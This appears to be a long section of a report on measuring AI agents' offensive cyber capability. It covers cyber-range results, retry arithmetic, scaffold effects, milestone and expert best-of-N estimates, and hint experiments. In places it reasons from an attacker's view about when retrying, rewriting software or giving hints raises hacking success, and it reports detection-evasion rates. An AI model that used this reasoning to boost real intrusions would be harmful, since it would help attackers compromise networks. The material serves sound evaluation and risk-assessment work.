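A shared hidden cause also breaks the condition, and here it makes the agent more dangerous than the calculation implies. Suppose an agent has all the knowledge it needs for a campaign 10% of the time and none of it otherwise. Each of two milestones then has a 10% success rate when tested separately. The agent passes both at the first try 10% of the time, because an agent that can pass the first can also pass the second. If the milestones were independent, it would pass both only 1% of the time. Correlation therefore makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed, even though it makes retrying a single step less useful than the formula predicts.

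### Current models on cyber ranges

The best recent models often finish cyber ranges without any help. The table shows how many runs succeeded in UK AISI's tests during 2026.

| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
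| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the newer Mythos figures. For two attempts at The Last Ones, the estimator gives a 53% chance of at least one success for the earlier checkpoint and 87% for the newer one. An attacker who could repeat the attack freely would have little need to rescue a failed run.

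Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range, and its results came out on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Both Astra models worked without human help. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Under METR's guidelines, this would count as a spurious failure, and an operator could have dealt with it by starting again. The paper also reports that a configuration error gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The agents had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively began with a foothold. The results are therefore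 better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different prompts.

When an agent succeeds on every attempt, an operator has no failures to rescue, so finding such failures now requires harder targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of systems but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. It is unclear how much help the model would have needed to succeed against those targets.

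### When a target allows no clean retry

This arithmetic holds only if the target is in the same state for each retry and nobody has noticed the earlier attempts. Evaluators can arrange this by resetting the test machines, but an attacker can't reset a real company's network. A failed attempt may crash the system, lock the account or alert the staff, who may then block the way in.

Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and each failure carries a 30% chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who makes up to five attempts would then succeed about 24% of the time, compared with 41% if there were no risk of being shut out. With no limit on attempts, the attacker would still succeed only 27% of the time, whereas success would be practically certain without that risk.

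The ranges leave out most of this danger. UK AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team to watch and respond. Irregular tested evasion separately from simulated network attacks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 52% on evasion and 100% on network attacks, compared with 51% and 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that the models' ability to attack has improved faster than their ability to avoid detection, though an average over test challenges isn't the probability of staying hidden on a particular network.

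How much repeated attempts matter depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to get into one particular company may have only one good chance. A criminal who would accept any of a thousand companies can treat each one as a new attempt, although the companies' defences may fail or hold for similar reasons. An operator's help matters more to the attacker with only one chance, because correcting a mistake before it raises an alarm may save an attempt that can't be repeated.

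### Performance against money spent

Each retry costs money, so a score is easier to interpret when evaluators also report what the agent spent. Constantin (2026) reports the costs for Zero Energy in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models succeeded in every run they finished, so a success rate alone would not show that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost well under half as much.

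Testing at a single fixed token budget can greatly underestimate a model's ability. UK AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens on cyber tasks, and solved some tasks for the first time with the larger budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models that attempted a set of 71 CTFs were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that the budget also affects how fast AI appears to be advancing.

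The fuller alternative is a curve that shows the score at each level of spending. In July 2026, METR proposed reducing such a curve to one number, which it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget. Agents tend to do better than humans on small budgets, but humans tend to catch up as budgets grow. If the expenditure horizon were $1,000, the agent would match or beat the human when each had $1,000 to spend, but lose when each had more.

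METR applied this measure to optimising NanoGPT, a small language model, not to hacking. The measure has no finite value if the agent wins at every budget, and it becomes unstable when the two curves rise at similar rates. The curves are also hard to measure, because an agent that knows it has $50 may work differently from one that expects $500. Evaluators therefore can't treat the progress of a $500 run at the $50 mark as the result for a $50 budget. The spending should cover everything the work required, including the operator's time in an assisted attack.

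The average cost of one success is a simpler measure for a task that either succeeds or fails. If attempts are independent and failures do no lasting harm, it equals the cost of an attempt divided by the probability of success. At $168 per attempt, an agent that succeeded 10% of the time would cost an average of $1,680 per success.

The same calculation can be used to work out when helping an agent is cheaper than retrying. In AutoPenBench, the agent with human assistance solved about three times as many tasks as the one working alone. If help tripled the chance of success on a single task, it would be worth paying for as long as it cost less than about twice the price of the run. For a run that costs a few dollars, that covers only minutes of a skilled person's time, so retrying is usually cheaper, but for a run that costs $168, it might cover a few hours.

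But AutoPenBench's two agents also differed in design, and its averages cover tasks that vary widely in difficulty. On a task that the agent never solves alone, retrying is useless, and even expensive human help may be worthwhile.

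## Checking how much the surrounding software matters

When an agent fails every attempt at a task, the model may lack the ability, or its scaffold (the software around the model) may be holding it back. An attacker who suspects the scaffold is the problem can rewrite it or download a different one, so anyone interpreting a failing score needs to know how good the evaluators' scaffold was.

### How a scaffold can sink a run

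A model can act only through the tools its scaffold provides. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a research scaffold whose network tool couldn't hold an interactive session. Largely for that reason, its agent failed two web challenges with each of the three models tested. Another scaffold let its agent install its own tools and type commands directly, and that agent solved both challenges with the strongest model.

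Memory matters too, especially on long tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on it and explained the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the benchmark's standard software threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to make sense of the game again with only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also began deleting the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and to summarise the record when it grew too long, which it calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. (The score depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people, so it isn't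 simply the share of games solved.)

A step limit can stop an agent that is still making progress. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised the limit from 10 to 30 rounds on three sets of CTFs. Success rates rose, but the gains shrank as the limit increased. Some agents spent the extra rounds repeating one command, and long runs could exceed the model's context window.

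The scaffold also controls what happens after an error. For METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluator added automatic retries for model requests that timed out. Without retries, a brief network fault could end a run, which would be a spurious failure under METR's guidelines.

### Paying once or paying every time

Repairing the scaffold once takes less time than helping during each run only if there are enough runs. If a programmer needs 20 hours to fix the way a scaffold summarises long runs, and an operator would otherwise spend 10 minutes per run noticing and restating a lost detail, the repair saves time only after 120 runs. An attacker planning a handful of runs against one company would do better to help by hand, while a criminal group planning thousands would do better to fix the software.

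Attackers often don't have to write the surrounding software themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI offer coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and any developer who uses OpenAI's programming interface can switch on the two memory settings. If evaluators used worse software than this, their score understates what an attacker could achieve with almost no extra work.

A scaffold can't supply a fact that matters on only one network, so an operator may still have to provide it during the run.

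### What $36 of computing bought

Wei and colleagues asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. Their hypothetical attacker can change both the model and the scaffold, but has no expert knowledge, no stronger model to learn from, and no feedback except from the agent's own attempts. They excluded outside help because it would obscure how much of the risk came from the model. The computing budget was eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36.

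The study tested five kinds of change: more attempts, longer runs, revised instructions, further training of the model, and a reorganised workflow. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open model from 2024. The budget comparison used 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students.

The unimproved agent solved 58% of the challenges on average with one attempt at each. Revising the instructions after each failure helped most. It raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more of the 36 challenges. It also worked better than repeating the same attempt, so a score based on ten identical attempts can understate how often an attacker would succeed by changing something between attempts.

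Some of that gain comes from retrying rather than better software. The 58% is based on one attempt per challenge, whereas the improved rate counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Reorganising the workflow, which is closest to what people usually mean by a better scaffold, also helped, but results varied a lot between versions, and searching for a good one used a lot of computing.

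The software also has to revise the instructions again for each new task, so this resembles an operator's correction more than a one-off repair. The difference is that the model does the operator's job, and the attacker pays for computing instead of someone's time.

Most of the cheap gains also depend on the attacker being able to reset the target and try again. If the target can't be reset, Wei and colleagues allow only one try. The attacker then has to rely mainly on improvements made beforehand, which tend to be too expensive for a small budget.

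The $36 covers only the chip rental, not the researchers' work building the system. The 40% also doesn't apply to a current frontier model, which would probably solve most of these challenges without any changes and so have little room to improve. But a real attacker could use methods the study ruled out, such as having a person read the failed runs and rewrite the instructions. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes the improvement available to an attacker as a bubble around the model, which grows if the developer lets customers retrain the model or query it repeatedly.

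### Four scaffolds and three models

The CTF study published in February 2026 compares scaffolds more directly. It tested four, which it calls frameworks, with each of three Claude models. The 17 challenges were written for a live competition, so the models couldn't have seen published solutions. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a spending limit that rose each time ($3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5). The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

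| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security assistant | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best scaffold solved nine more challenges than the worst with Sonnet 4.5, but only two more with Haiku 3.5. Good software helped Sonnet use the ability it already had, but it couldn't make up for Haiku's weaker ability. Lack of time doesn't explain Haiku's failures, since it averaged at least 150 minutes per challenge in every category in the best scaffold, while Sonnet never averaged more than 84.

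Sonnet in the worst scaffold and Haiku in the best each solved 3 of 17 challenges. A reader who saw only that score couldn't tell the two agents apart, but the difference matters a great deal for risk. An attacker could improve the Sonnet agent by switching scaffolds, but would need a better model to improve the Haiku agent.

The scaffold also mattered more for some tasks than for others. The NYU agent with Sonnet solved all three cryptography challenges, as the two leading scaffolds did, because these needed little more than writing and running a program. It fell behind on forensics, where it solved one of four challenges and the leaders solved three. Both of the weaker scaffolds were research tools made for CTFs. They restricted the agent to a fixed set of custom tools, while the leaders gave it an ordinary command line.

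The study attributes the leaders' success to flexible tools and longer-range planning. That is plausible, but the scaffolds differed in many ways and nobody tested those features separately. With only 17 challenges, the gap between 12 and 11 is too small to be meaningful. Haiku may also have solved only the few easiest challenges, so scaffolds might have made more difference to its results on an easier set.

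Even the best combination failed five challenges. The scaffold's developers later helped the agent solve two of them while it was running, so better software had not removed the need for an operator.

### Large differences outside hacking

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had tested every model with CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold, until an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, tried Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

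| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but its score nearly doubled in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard, lists its total cost as $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. Correcting the grading and removing an impossible task then raised its Claude Code score from 78% to 95%, an increase unrelated to the scaffold. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be luck.

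The team didn't know why the newer models gained so much. Anthropic may have trained them to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, evaluators could underestimate newer models by testing them with a scaffold carefully built for older ones.

Current models show a similar gap on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

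OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a setup that raised its scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. They ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long records. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

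The adapted software let the model keep its own earlier thinking but gave it no help with the puzzles. The ability to solve the games was therefore the model's, and the standard software had hidden much of it. The Next Web's headline about the result, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the role of the harness (what earlier sections call a scaffold).

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard software is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. The adapted software shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is usually the relevant one for judging misuse, since an attacker has no reason to choose the worse setup.

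Mixing scores from the standard and adapted software can badly distort a trend. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score came from the standard software and the September score from the adapted software. With the standard software both times, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That increase is still enormous, but part of the apparent jump came from the change of software.

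### Whether a better scaffold works elsewhere

A scaffold may score well only because someone tuned it to one benchmark. If so, its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real attack, and evaluators who search for the best possible setup will overestimate the danger.

METR's results give this objection some support. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple scaffold of METR's own, using Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, another METR scaffold, using GPT-5. It estimated a time horizon for each combination on tasks that were largely software work, then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

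So Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench, but no better in Claude Code than in a different alternative on METR's tasks. The difference in tasks could explain this, but it may also be that Claude Code is no better than any competent scaffold and CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5 badly. If so, evaluators need only avoid a bad scaffold, not find the perfect one, and the easiest way to check whether a scaffold is bad is to try a second.

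The best scaffold may also depend on the model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

Letting a model keep its reasoning should help on almost any long task, and OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. Instructions written around one competition's challenges are much less likely to help elsewhere. Wei and colleagues selected their workflows on 54 practice challenges and scored them on 36 others, which guards against memorised answers. But both sets came from the same competition, so the result doesn't show that the workflows would help on a different kind of target.

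An attacker's scaffold only has to work on the intended target. But attackers can rarely practise there without being noticed, so they have to prepare on something similar and face much the same transfer problem as the evaluators.

METR also says its test may underestimate commercial scaffolds, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Two scaffolds that perform equally well without help may therefore differ when an operator can respond.

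### What a report should disclose

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, on what makes such results acceptable. He considers general settings that any customer can use to be fair, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". A safety evaluation needs to disclose more than that, because its readers also have to judge whether an attacker could easily do better. They need to know:

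- which scaffold and version the evaluators used, what they changed, and whether they or the developer had tuned it for this model
- which tools the agent had, and whether it could install others
- what the agent could remember from one step to the next, and what happened when the record grew too long
- the limits on steps, tokens, time and attempts, and how many runs hit them
- how the software handled crashes and timeouts
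- which tasks the evaluators used to improve the scaffold, and which they kept for the final score
- the score and cost with at least one other good scaffold.

METR's comparison covers most of this. It describes the changes to both commercial scaffolds and gives the token budgets (8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5). METR was concerned that Claude Code might need more, so it repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, but the estimate barely changed. It also read transcripts from tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own, and found that the grading software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

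The test with 32 million tokens shows that the original limit wasn't holding the agent back. Wei and colleagues recommend that anyone running a cyber evaluation do a similar test, raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publish the evidence that it has. They compared seven earlier evaluations, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and government institutes. Most allowed repeated attempts, but only two varied the length of the runs, and none tested revised instructions, further training or a reorganised workflow.

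A score that has stopped rising with more steps can still be too low if the agent lacks a tool it needs. In the CTF study, some agents used the rest of their budget trying to fix problems in the surrounding software (the scaffold), which they could not change. More steps would not have helped those agents, but a different scaffold might have.

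## Measuring success with hints and prepared steps

If an agent still fails with a good scaffold, a large budget and many attempts, evaluators can give it a fixed amount of help and see whether it succeeds. They might start it partway through the task, let an expert choose among the actions it proposes, or give it a hint before it begins.

Tests with hints and prepared steps supplement the usual score, which is the share of tasks completed. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers 19 hacking benchmarks, finds that this share is still the main result reported.

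### Starting the agent partway through

The "Implement paper" test, in which the agent started from a prepared state at each milestone, used Google DeepMind's milestone method. Evaluators measure how often the agent completes each milestone, then multiply the results to estimate how often it would complete the whole task:

P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

P(M2 | M1) is the probability that the agent completes the second milestone, given that the first is complete. Partial credit doesn't measure this probability for an agent that gets stuck at the first milestone of an ordinary run, because the agent never tries the second.

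The method is most useful when success is rare. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one 5% of the time, so it completes the task about once in 400 runs. If evaluators do 100 full runs, they have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If they test each milestone 100 times instead, they can expect about five successes at each, which is enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate.

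The separate results also show where help would matter most. Suppose an agent passes each of three milestones in a task 90% of the time, but passes the only other milestone just 2% of the time. It would complete the whole task about 1.5% of the time, or 73% if an operator did the hard step. But the method doesn't measure how long the operator would need for that step, or include the work of preparing the starting points. The bounds on long campaigns that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated also leave out this preparation.

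*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. The tasks were puzzles, calculations and short programs rather than attacks, and each had two to eight milestones. The researchers ran each task from start to finish 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times.

The researchers first graded the full runs under a strict rule, which required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order, as well as the right final answer. Under this rule, the measured success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. They then graded the same runs by the final answer alone, which is usually what matters in practice. The measured rate was then above the interval on seven of the ten tasks and inside it on the other three.

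Two of the seven were near misses that could be due to chance. On one, the agent succeeded in 76% of runs, just above the interval's upper limit of 75.3%. Others missed by much more. In a task where puzzles led the agent through a series of folders, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent reached the right final answer 79% of the time.

The estimates were too low because the formula assumes that the agent must complete every milestone in the chosen order. In 33 of the 100 runs of the folder task, the agent got the right final answer without meeting the strict rule. It may have found another route, guessed a step or failed to report one properly. The milestone method gives no credit in any of these cases, although the difference wouldn't matter to an attacker.

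Højmark and colleagues had picked tasks with a natural order, which favoured the method. They expect the problem to be worse in complex work, where there are usually several reasonable starting points. Many attack targets also have several. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes tests on three deliberately vulnerable machines. Two had one clear route, so the researchers scored them with a checklist of subtasks. The third had several independent weaknesses and no single intended route, so they gave it no checklist.

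The starting point also affects the measured success rate. Højmark and colleagues started each later milestone from one of the agent's own successful runs, picked at random. If the agent has never passed the earlier milestone, evaluators have to use a human-written solution instead. That solution may be easier for the agent to continue from than its own work because it is tidier, or harder because it is unfamiliar. Starting from a human-written solution is closer to a rescue in which the operator does the difficult step and hands the task back.

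### Letting an expert choose the next action

Google DeepMind's researchers had a second method for tasks that the agent couldn't solve even with milestones. They called it expert best-of-N, and it works as follows:

1. Whenever the agent is about to act, the software asks the model for N possible next actions.
2. It ranks them from most to least likely, according to the probabilities that the model assigns to them.
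3. A human expert picks the first one that they think will make progress, and the agent carries it out.

The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent needed. Picking the i-th proposal counts as log2(i(i+1)) bits of help, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The first proposal counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6, the third as about 3.6 and the sixteenth as about 8.1.

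The researchers then used the total number of bits to estimate how often the agent would succeed alone. If the total is b bits, the estimate is 2 to the power of minus b. For example, suppose a task takes two actions, and the expert picks the first proposal for the first action and the third proposal for the second.

- The cost is log2(1 × 2) + log2(3 × 4), or about 4.6 bits.
- The implied probability of success is 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/24, or about 4%.

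The formula comes from assuming that the useful proposal is first in the list with probability 1/2, second with probability 1/6, third with probability 1/12, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. They are the same for every model and task, so they don't reflect how good a particular model's proposals are.

Højmark and colleagues tried this on the same ten tasks, with 16 proposals at each step and three assisted runs per task. The table compares the results of both methods with how often the agent reached the right final answer without help.

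| Task | Agent alone | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Analysing a sales file | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Calculating quantities of a gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Scripts for a number sequence | 76% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Working out who gave no gift | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
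| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Calculating with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Converting a marathon pace | 25% | 18% | 0.0% |
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Expert best-of-N was too low on every task, usually by a large factor. It also gave the easiest task a lower estimate than the hardest. Chance doesn't explain the result, even though each task had only three assisted runs. The researchers left failed assisted runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

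This happens because even the first proposal counts as 1 bit of help, which halves the estimated probability. If 15 of the 16 proposals would make progress, the agent would probably have managed the step without help, so the estimate should hardly fall. Eight easy steps in a row give an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%, which is what the doubling task received for its eight steps.

Changing the conversion formula wouldn't solve this. Højmark and colleagues point out that someone could add trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task until it needed as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different success rates, so no formula could convert that number of bits correctly for both. The researchers think a different assumption about the ranking might reduce the problem but not remove it.

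### Why bits are not minutes

The number of bits depends only on the positions of the chosen proposals, so it doesn't measure how much work an operator would have to do. An expert might study a difficult step for an hour and then pick the first proposal, which counts as 1 bit. At another step, the twelfth proposal might be obviously right, and picking it would take seconds but count as 7.3 bits.

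The total also grows with the length of the run, even if the agent needs no help. In a run of 30 actions where the agent's first proposal was always good enough, the operator would have nothing to do, but the total would still be 30 bits, which implies a chance of success of less than one in a billion.

A real operator isn't restricted to a list of proposals, either. They can type a correction, supply a password or do a step themselves, none of which is measured in bits. They also wouldn't normally want to approve every action. Over 30 actions with 16 proposals each, the expert might have to read as many as 480.

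Expert best-of-N can still show whether the model is able to come up with the right action at all. If a good action often appears further down the list, the operator only has to recognise it. If none of the 16 proposals is good, someone has to think of the action, which generally takes more skill.

### Giving the same hint to every agent

Hints are easier to compare between models because every model can get the same text before the run starts. *Cybench* (2024), an early CTF benchmark, let evaluators guide an agent by splitting a task into subtasks. Without that guidance, the eight models tested solved none of the tasks that had taken human teams more than 11 minutes.

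OpenAI used a similar approach in 2025 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models on two small cyber ranges. In one setting, the model got only the goal and a key to the first machine. In another, it also got a rough plan. In the last, it got part of a program for solving the scenario.

Neither model completed either range unaided or with the plan, even with 12 attempts counted together. With the partial program, both models completed both ranges, even though OpenAI counted only single attempts in that setting. The plan did get the models through more of the milestones, but on the larger range they got stuck where they had to run their own code on a web server. The partial program got them past that point.

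Some older models couldn't use the help. On the larger range, they sometimes failed to read the program properly, so how much a hint helps depends partly on how well the model can follow it.

OpenAI concluded that the two models did not pose a high risk of operating autonomously, because they could not succeed without the program. This conclusion is reasonable for autonomy, but it doesn't cover an attacker who already has such a program or can write one.

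Models have improved greatly since then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model completed 7 of 11 long attack scenarios. But it solved only 19 of 197 challenges in another set, so evaluators could still test the effect of hints on plenty of failures.

### Which hints helped in AgentCyberRange

The most detailed hint results come from AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026. Its eight ranges test post-exploitation, which means spreading from a first compromised machine into the rest of a network. A separate set of web tasks uses 15 real applications containing 110 weaknesses. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the researchers planted the other 36.

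Each track has three hint levels, and each level includes the information from the one before. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the strongest of the six systems tested.

| Track | What the agent knew at the start | Average of three runs | At least one success in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | The application's address | 16.1% | 28.2% |
| Web | Also which pages had weaknesses | 32.1% | 47.3% |
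| Web | Also the type of each weakness | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Network | The entry point | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Network | Also a map of the network | 32.5% | 43.9% |
| Network | Also specific weaknesses, including where to find some leaked credentials | 46.3% | 68.3% |

(Liu and colleagues label the averages "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but they are single-run success rates. The last column is pass@3 in the usual sense.)

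On the web tasks, telling the agent where to look doubled its success rate, while telling it the type of weakness added almost nothing. This fits the failures that Liu and colleagues examined, in which agents mostly stayed on the obvious pages. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 35% for weaknesses two interactions into an application to 11% for those six interactions in.

On the networks, giving agents the map made almost no difference, while telling them the specific weaknesses raised success by about 14 percentage points. An agent with a map still had to work out which machines were worth attacking, and 113 of the 156 machines were decoys.

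Page locations raised the average web score of all six systems, and specific weaknesses raised the average network score of all six. Smaller differences are probably noise. For example, GPT-5.5's pass@3 on the web tasks fell by almost 4 points when it got more information, and Claude Opus 4.7's average network score fell from 15.0% to 10.6% when it got the map.

Hints could also narrow the gap between models. Without hints, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, had a web pass@3 of 18.2%, compared with 28.2% for GPT-5.5. With the full hints, both reached 43.6%. Ranking models by their unaided performance may therefore be a poor guide to which would be most dangerous when used by someone who knows the target.

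Even with the full hints, GPT-5.5 missed two-thirds of the web weaknesses and more than half of the network targets in an average run. Missing information was a large part of the problem, but the agents also struggled to turn the information into a working attack within the step limits, which were tighter for web tasks (150 steps) than for the ranges.

The web scores are an imperfect measure of danger because they give the share of listed weaknesses that the agent exploited, and an intruder may need only one. Across its three unaided runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the 110 weaknesses, but these were spread over 12 of the 15 applications.

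The hints may also look more helpful than they were. The grading program credited only weaknesses on the benchmark's list, and agents sometimes found real ones that weren't on it, including a previously unknown flaw in the popular program ComfyUI. Hints pointed the agents at the listed weaknesses, so some of the increase from 16.1% to 32.1% may come from agents spending less time on genuine weaknesses that earned no credit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading can miss valid alternative routes, the same fault that made the milestone estimates too low.

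### Hints about weaknesses that professionals had found

In their December 2025 study of a university network, Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that professional human testers had reported and their own agent, ARTEMIS, had missed. They then had ARTEMIS, running on GPT-5, look for each weakness with five levels of hint based on the testers' findings, allowing up to two hours per attempt.

ARTEMIS found each of the four weaknesses at least once. It found three with the most detailed hint, two with the medium hint, two with the low hint, none with only background information, and one with only the name of the machine. It made a single attempt at each combination of weakness and hint, so the order of the middle levels means little. The study is inconsistent about the fourth weakness, a remote-control console. The results table shows successes with the medium hint and with the machine's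 name alone, but the text reports them with the medium and high hints. Either way, the two weakest hints led to at most one success in eight attempts.

With weak hints, ARTEMIS often missed the intended weakness, reported a minor or unusable one on the same machine and moved on. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent's main difficulty was recognising a weakness, not exploiting it once it knew what to look for.

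An operator could therefore have rescued these searches by describing the weakness, but telling the agent to look harder at a particular machine would rarely have been enough. Some descriptions would have been much harder to come up with than others. Eight of the ten professionals found the console, so a competent tester would probably have noticed it. Only one professional reported a database weakness that was also among the four, although each had up to ten hours on the network. ARTEMIS needed the most detailed hint to find the database weakness.

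### Whether an ordinary operator could give the same hints

The people who wrote these hints knew the answer, so the gains may be much larger than an ordinary operator could produce. The results support this objection. An operator might have a network map or be able to put one together, but a map hardly helped. Naming a suspicious machine is even easier, and it rarely worked for ARTEMIS. OpenAI's rough plan helped the models make progress but not finish. The large gains came from the location of a weakness, a description of it or part of a working solution, and an operator who didn't know the answer would have had to do much of the attack to get any of these.

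An operator who doesn't know the answer will also give wrong hints, but none of these experiments included any. Suppose an agent succeeds 16% of the time alone, 32% with a correct hint, and 8% with a wrong one that wastes its budget. If the operator is right half the time, the agent succeeds 20% of the time. That is a gain of 4 percentage points, compared with 16 if every hint were correct. Wrong hints are easy to give on a network full of decoys. In AgentCyberRange, a machine picked at random would be a decoy 72% of the time.

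The objection matters less when a weakness is already public. About half of the weaknesses in AgentCyberRange's web applications were public, as were some of those in its networks. For an attacker who can look up the weakness, or an insider who knows about it, the results with hints may be more accurate than the unaided score. Evaluators could make this easier to judge by reporting the effect of hints separately for public and undisclosed weaknesses.

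They could also test the objection directly by having people who haven't seen the solution write the hints after a fixed amount of time with the target. Their wrong hints would count along with the right ones. Another group of agents could get only general advice, the kind an experienced tester would give about any network. If general advice produced most of the gain, an operator could rescue many failed attempts with little effort. If only the solution-based hints worked, most of the effort in a rescue would go into finding the weakness.

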